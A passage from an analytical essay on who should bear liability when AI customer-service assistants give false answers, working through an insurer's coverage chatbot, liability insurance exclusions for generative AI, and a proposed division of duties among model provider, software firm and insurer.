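The check blocks about 297 wrong answers and 460 right ones. If an employee handles each of those questions at a cost of €3, the firm or the insurer pays about €2,270 more, and the break-even claim rate rises from 1.35 to about 5.2 percent. Having an employee read all 10,000 replies, at two minutes each and €30 an hour, would cost about €10,000. That is far less than the harm, but nearly 12 times what the firm expects to pay in claims.

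Checking also takes time. Many assistants display each word as the model produces it, so the customer can start reading almost at once. If a second model has to check the whole reply first, the customer sees nothing until both models have finished. A builder could show the text first and correct it afterward, but some customers would leave before seeing the correction.

The court cases offer some evidence of what builders do. Aesthetify and Air Canada both turned their attention to their chatbots' errors after a complaint, which fits the theory because a complaint makes a remote cost likely. But companies that test carefully are less likely to end up in court, so these cases can't show how common poor testing is. The AI Act also doesn't require builders of ordinary assistants to publish their test results.

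Model providers disclose more than they would if liability were their only concern. OpenAI, for example, publishes hallucination rates even though its contract disclaims accuracy. But the software firm can't learn from those rates or from independent tests how often a model omits conditions from insurance policies.

### Reasons to check anyway

The calculation for the insurer's assistant included only claims. On that basis, the check cost €206 more than it saved, or about 70 cents for each of the 297 errors it prevents. If the average error costs the insurer more than that in phone calls, complaints and lost customers, the check is worth buying at a claim rate of 1 percent. Even with the cost of blocked replies included, the gap is only about €8.40 per error.

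Reputation gives the insurer a stronger reason to check than its suppliers have. Its name is on the assistant, and a customer who has to pay €900 after following the assistant's advice may switch to a competitor. The software firm mostly risks losing the insurer's business, and the model provider's name may never come up. But the insurer can give its suppliers a reason to check by making it a condition of the contract, asking for results on its own policy questions, and refusing to renew if it finds too many errors in the logs. A large insurer has the leverage to insist on this, but a small clinic that buys a standard chatbot probably doesn't.

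Providers also compete for builders who want accurate models. Invented legal citations appear to have declined while providers' contracts still disclaimed accuracy, and Charlotin largely credits the decline to better models and tools. Liability is therefore not providers' only reason to improve accuracy.

A provider can also spread the cost of a fix over thousands of products, so the cost per assistant may be far below €1,000. But builders will pay extra only for the losses they expect to avoid. At a claim rate of 1 percent, the fix saves the software firm at most €240. The firm has no financial reason to pay for preventing the other €23,760 of harm, so the provider can't charge for it.

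Some providers make money from verification. Google sells builders tools that test whether retrieved passages are sufficient, and any provider that charges by the amount of text processed earns more when a builder uses its model to check replies. This gives providers a good reason to make checking easy, but less reason to make models whose replies don't need it.

### What liability insurers will cover

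A software firm can also buy liability insurance. According to Shavell's survey, the effect on care depends on whether the insurer can see what precautions the firm takes. If it can, it can charge a careful firm less, which gives the firm a reason to be careful. If it can't, full coverage would remove that reason, so such policies usually leave part of the risk with the firm, which still tends to take too little care.

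Many liability insurers have begun to exclude generative AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for the US industry, introduced an exclusion for commercial general liability policies in January 2026. Businesses buy these basic policies to cover claims from outsiders. The exclusion removes coverage for harm arising from generative AI in three categories: bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," which includes defamation.

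Verisk, ISO's parent company, defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses. Its general liability exclusion forms let insurers "generally exclude this emerging exposure," according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. In *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), an insurance lawyer told Insurance Journal that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the forms.

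*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August and that no state-licensed insurer offered a product to replace the lost coverage. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that businesses using generative AI anywhere in their work may have coverage gaps their brokers haven't noticed.

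For the insurer's assistant, the effect depends on the type of loss. The ISO exclusion could apply if a false answer led to the knee injury, or if the assistant accused a physiotherapy clinic of fraud. The exclusion makes little difference to the €900 bill, because general liability policies don't normally cover purely financial losses. Software firms buy errors and omissions insurance for those losses, which covers mistakes in professional work. But Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading to these policies.

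Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report's warning that this omission could lead to disputed claims. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, also expects disputes over how far explicit exclusions reach. The outdated physiotherapy clause would make a good test case. A liability insurer could argue that the loss arose out of generative AI because a model wrote the false sentence. The software firm could reply that the real cause was an old file, which would have misled customers just as badly on an ordinary web page.

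Fewer policies expressly cover AI errors. Fenwick compares this to cyber risk, which insurers first excluded from ordinary policies and later covered separately. In 2025 the start-up Armilla introduced a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies that face claims over their chatbots' mistakes. It pays when the AI performs worse than expected from an initial assessment. Such a policy might help if a new model version suddenly guessed more often, but it would be less useful for an assistant that had been wrong 4 percent of the time from the start.

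The assessment lets the liability insurer see the firm's precautions, as Shavell's theory requires. But the insurer saves money only on claims it would have had to pay, so its discount can't make up for the customers who never claim. At a claim rate of 1 percent, the software firm's €800 check would save the insurer €594, which is the largest discount it could afford to offer.

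## How should the duties be divided?

Insurance can pay for a false answer, but somebody still has to decide which company should have prevented it. CoSAI's *Who’s Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026) describes how the argument usually goes: the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider points to its customer, and the application team cites the model's limitations. (CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group.)

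There are at least five ways to settle that argument. They give different results for three failures of the insurer's assistant:

- Stale document: the insurer changed its terms in January but never sent the new file, so the assistant repeats last year's rule.
- Contradicted passage: the search finds the current clause, which requires a referral, but the model replies that the customer doesn't need one.
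- Silent update: the software firm's check compares every quotation in a reply with the policy. The provider replaces the model without notice, and the new version marks quotations differently. The check no longer finds any quotations to compare, so it lets through replies it used to block.

| Proposal | Stale document | Contradicted passage | Silent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the failed part is responsible | Insurer, perhaps with the firm | Provider, perhaps with the firm | Unclear |
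| Whoever could have prevented the error most cheaply is responsible | Insurer | Firm or provider, depending on the cost of each fix | Provider, unless the firm could have kept the old version |
| The insurer pays first and then seeks recourse | Insurer | Insurer, then whoever its contracts reach | Insurer, then whoever its contracts reach |
| All three companies are jointly liable | Any of them, including the provider | Any of them | Any of them |
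| The provider owes a duty of truthfulness | Little help | Provider | Provider, but the duty doesn't clearly include notice |

### Control of the part that failed

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, argues that duties should be divided according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. A company with more control over how an AI system works would have more responsibility for preventing harm. For the AI Act's accuracy duty, the model provider would train a robust model and disclose its known limits, the application builder would validate it for the particular use, and the deploying company would monitor its performance. Teichmann thinks this division would prevent anyone from escaping responsibility by blaming someone else.

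Responsibility for the reply that contradicted the passage is fairly easy to assign, because only the provider controls how the model was trained. But the firm controls the check that should have caught it. Likewise, the insurer controls its policy terms, while the firm decides whether the search ignores old documents.

The silent update is the hardest case because the new model works and the check does what the firm programmed it to do, but the two are no longer compatible. For unclear cases, Teichmann would ask who controls the relevant aspect and can fix it. Here both companies qualify, since the provider could have given notice and the firm could have programmed the check to block any reply without a quotation. As Reed and colleagues observe, no single organization controls the whole chain.

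Someone also has to find out which part failed. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) tested this with a simulated supply chain in which six AI agents each handled one step, such as manufacturing or inspection, and filed a report. Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps and asked another model, acting as auditor, to identify the step. In one set of runs, the auditor succeeded in only 4.1 percent of the cases where no agent had named the right step, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. The same auditor succeeded in 60.3 percent of those cases when it had the original documentation instead of the reports.

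The main problem was a single line in which each agent named the step it suspected. When Arslan deleted that line, the auditor's success rate rose from 4.1 to 45.2 percent. But in cases where an agent had suspected the right step, deleting the line lowered the rate from 70.5 to 55.7 percent. The auditors were AIs reading invented shipping records, so the numbers may not apply to lawyers arguing about a chatbot. Still, the result is a good reason to keep the retrieved passages, the model version and the reply itself, rather than rely on each company's account of what went wrong.

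Defenders of the control principle can avoid some of this investigation by assigning tasks before anything fails. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises each organization to take on the tasks for which it has enough information and capability, or substantially more than others in the chain. A company that skipped one of its tasks would then be responsible for skipping it, even if nobody could reconstruct the whole error.

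### The cheapest precaution

Economists often want liability to fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* applies the idea to investment firms that use a general AI model. Such a firm is far more likely than the model's developer to be good at preventing securities violations, partly because it can have a dedicated compliance team.

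The same reasoning works well for the stale document. The insurer can send a file in a few minutes, while the provider would have to keep track of the policy terms of every insurer whose assistant uses its model. However, the firm could program its software once to reject expired documents for all its customers, which may complicate this. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that one central design change is often cheaper than constant care by every user.

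For the contradicted passage, which company is the cheaper avoider depends on numbers a court is unlikely to have. In the earlier example, the firm's check cost €800 and caught 297 errors, or about €2.70 per error. Suppose the provider could spend €1 million on a training fix that prevents 120 errors in each similar product. With 1,000 such products, the fix costs €8.33 per error, so the firm is the cheaper avoider. With 10,000 products, it costs €0.83 per error, so the provider is the cheaper avoider. Their costs per error are equal at about 3,100 products. Assigning the duty only to the cheaper avoider can also be a mistake, because both precautions may be worth their cost.

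The best choice of who should be liable can change as models improve. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert, such as a doctor, who decides whether to use an AI system and whether to pay to verify its answer. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy, which the expert can't observe. If the expert is liable for harm to clients, she has the right incentive to verify, but the developer has no reason to invest. Making the developer liable leads it to invest, but distorts the expert's incentive to verify.

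De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable is better only when verification is critical and liability makes her verify. Once the technology is accurate enough, making the developer liable is better. They also consider a rule under which the developer is liable instead of the expert if she verified the answer. This leaves even fewer cases in which the expert should be liable whether or not she verifies, but it requires a court to establish whether she did. Their model has only two parties, so it can't be used to divide responsibility between the software firm and the insurer.

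Defenders can reply that courts don't need exact figures. For the silent update, one notice from the provider is obviously cheaper than daily testing by thousands of builders. But if the provider had offered a dated version that stayed the same, the firm might have avoided the problem by changing one setting.

### The insurer pays first

Stanford law professor Mark Lemley, quoted in the law school's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*, expects liability to fall generally on the company that deploys the technology, which might then be able to sue the model's developer. The Canadian and German chatbot rulings did place liability on the deployer.

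This means the insurer pays the customer in all three cases. The insurer chose the assistant, saves money by using it, and has a contract with at least one of the assistant's suppliers.

The second half often fails because of the contract terms and liability caps described earlier. The provider might lose a few hundred euros at most over the silent update, which misled customers of many products. Defenders can reply that the insurer should negotiate better terms before it buys, but only a large insurer is likely to succeed.

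Lemley adds that much depends on how the deploying company fine-tunes the model. If the company had fine-tuned it on old customer chats, for example, the provider could argue that the contradiction came from that training.

### Joint liability

Joint liability, which EU product liability law already uses for injuries, lets the customer collect the full amount from any responsible company, even if the software firm is bankrupt. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) makes the related moral argument that responsibility for AI output is spread among several parties, but that this neither dilutes it nor makes everyone's share equal. An institution that allows unverified AI output into important work also bears responsibility.

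The main problem is the stale document. If all three companies were liable for every false answer, the provider would have to pay for errors caused by a document it had no way of knowing was out of date, and it might raise its prices or stop serving insurers.

Defenders of joint liability can limit it to companies that contributed a defect, as the EU rules do. That protects the provider in the stale document case, but someone again has to identify the defective part. Earlier work by Hay and Spier, summarized by De Chiara and colleagues, offers a different compromise in which a manufacturer covers only the part of the loss that the user of its product can't pay. If the software firm owed €60,000 but had only €50,000, the provider would owe the remaining €10,000.

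### A legal duty of truthfulness

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a duty to minimize "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about a single spectacular error than about subtle errors that gradually damage science, education and shared knowledge. The duty would apply to model providers and to commercial applications built on their models, so the software firm could owe it too.

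Companies would have to align their models with reliable evidence and draw on diverse sources, instead of favoring whatever appears most often in the training data. They would report publicly on how they did this and involve the public, especially on contentious topics. The University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) adds practical measures, such as disclosing the models' limitations and building fact checking and confidence scores into their output.

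Wachter and colleagues find their most promising precedent in a German case from 2013. Google's autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" alongside a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions came from Google itself, even though its software based them on other people's searches. Google didn't have to filter suggestions in advance, but once someone notified it of a violation, it had to prevent similar ones. Wachter and colleagues compare this duty to fine-tuning a language model to correct known errors.

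They acknowledge that the ruling concerned damage to someone's reputation and doesn't create a general duty to be accurate. The physiotherapy answer damages nobody's reputation, so legislators would probably have to create such a duty.

The contradicted passage would be the strongest case for this duty, since the provider would have to make its models depart less often from reliable sources. The duty would do little about the stale document, because consulting more sources can't reveal a rule that only the insurer has, and adding other insurers' policies might make the answer worse. After the silent update, the provider might have to tell public institutions how it had aligned the new model, but the firm needs to know that quotations now look different.

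A common worry is that truth duties would let a regulator decide what is true. Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body should have that power, and that their duty concerns how companies investigate and justify claims. This is a good reply for disputed history, but it matters less for a question such as whether a referral is required, which has one correct answer that the insurer can look up.

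The proposal's greatest strength may be that a regulator could enforce it without waiting for customers to sue, since most never sue. The suggested confidence scores look less promising because such labels did little to change users' judgment in the experiments described earlier.

### The cloud comparison

Companies that rent computing power had a similar argument years ago. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) recalls that early cloud customers didn't know whether they or the cloud provider would be liable for a breach. The industry settled on a division of tasks. The cloud provider secures the infrastructure, and customers secure what they put on it, including their data, user accounts and settings. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* explains that the division depends on what the customer rents. In simplified form, it looks like this:

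| Security task | Customer rents machines | Customer rents a platform | Customer rents finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding the data center | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Updating the operating system | Customer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
| Securing the application | Customer | Mostly customer | Cloud provider |
| Deciding who may see which data | Customer | Customer | Customer |

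Microsoft uses the same three categories for AI. Its Copilot assistant counts as finished software, while a company that builds on a rented AI platform, as the insurer's software firm does, has to secure its own application and how people use it. CoSAI (2026) uses five layers, from the model supply chain up to the business that uses the product. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) makes a builder accountable for controls within its own infrastructure and products.

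These divisions work for security because a company can usually complete its task, and prove that it has, without the others. A guard can keep intruders out of the data center whatever passwords the customers choose. Accuracy, however, depends on everything that goes into an answer. A model can answer correctly from the January terms but incorrectly from last year's, and a different model can get the answer wrong even with the January terms.

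It is also easier to tell when a security task is complete than when an assistant is accurate enough. An operating system either has the latest update or it doesn't. Every assistant makes some errors, so someone has to set a threshold by deciding how many false answers to accept and how many good ones to withhold. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calls setting such a threshold an accountability decision and recommends that companies record their reasons for it.

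Model updates cause a further difficulty. When a cloud update breaks a customer's program, the program often crashes or shows an error message, but when a new model causes a problem, there is usually no such warning. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the system a regulator inspected may not be the one running a week later.

Cloud security has gray areas too, so the contrast shouldn't be overstated. One cloud security practice would transfer well to accuracy. Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) proposes that companies provide audit evidence wherever one company's work passes to another. Model companies would produce something like a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. An auditor couldn't certify that every coverage answer is true, but could confirm that the provider announced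 its updates and that the firm reran its tests.

### A table of duties for the insurer's assistant

The table below is one proposal for dividing the work. It assigns each task to the company with the best information and tools for it, and lists the evidence that would settle a dispute. The last column assumes that the assistant only explains coverage, except in entries that mention high-risk systems.

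| Duty | Responsible party | Evidence | Required now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish error and abstention rates | Provider | Dated results for each model version, including questions the supplied documents can't answer | Not expressly; the AI Act requires information on limitations but lists no error rate |
| Give notice of model changes | Provider | Dated notice, with the old version available while builders retest | Partly; OpenAI must announce material reductions in functionality, which may not include accuracy |
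| Curate sources | Insurer sends current terms; firm loads them and removes old ones | List of documents with start and end dates, and a record of each delivery | Not as a separate task, but EU insurance law forbids misleading information |
| Test likely questions | Firm runs the tests; insurer supplies correct answers | Questions, answers and results for each version | Contracts require customers to evaluate output but specify no test |
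| Check answers before customers see them | Firm | Result of each check, plus measured misses and false alarms | No general law; Anthropic requires human review of some coverage decisions |
| Keep logs | Firm, with access for the insurer | Question, passages, instructions, model version, reply and check result | For high-risk systems from December 2027 |
| Correct reported errors | Insurer takes reports and contacts affected customers; each company fixes its own part | Date of the report, cause, fix and new test result | For inaccurate personal data, and in some countries after notice of a reputational violation |

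Under this proposal, the insurer would compensate the customer first. It could then recover the money from any company that failed to do its task, and that company's contracts could not cap the amount below the loss. If every company did its task and the answer was still false, the insurer would bear the loss, because it chose to offer the assistant and benefits from it.

In the stale document case, the insurer would pay if it never sent the new terms, and the firm would pay if it received them but didn't load them. After a silent update, the provider would be responsible because it gave no notice. If it had given notice and the firm hadn't retested, the firm would be responsible.

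Responsibility is still hardest to assign for the contradicted passage. The firm would be responsible if it had no working check. If it had one that missed this error, the provider would be responsible only if its model contradicted sources noticeably more often than the published rate. Otherwise, the insurer would bear the loss, because it accepted some errors of this kind when it bought the product. One wrong reply can't show that the published rate was false, so the firm would need test results or a large number of logged replies to prove it.

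A model's general error rates are a poor measure of its accuracy on one country's health policies, but the firm could use a rise from one version to the next to decide which tests to rerun first. Providers would need an exception that lets them fix a dangerous security flaw immediately and give notice afterward.

The firm could object that it has most of the work. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) proposes testing finished applications, but warns that this could unintentionally shift the burden away from the developers of the leading models. It proposes the tests as a complement to the developers' own evaluations. The provider's two tasks in the table are important because the firm can't easily do either itself.

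Logs also create a privacy problem because they would contain customers' questions about their health. Under the AI Act, companies that deploy high-risk systems will have to keep logs for at least six months, while EU data protection law requires them to keep no more personal data than necessary. Teichmann suggests replacing names with codes as one way to reconcile the two. The firm could also keep the model version and document dates after deleting the conversations, but it could then no longer fully reconstruct an old reply.

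Most of the duties in the table would depend on contracts. An insurer with a million customers might get its software firm to accept these terms, but neither company could easily get a large model provider to accept uncapped liability. Legislators could start by requiring providers to publish error rates and announce model changes. Providers already test new versions and know when they will release them, so these two duties would probably add little work, and every builder would benefit.
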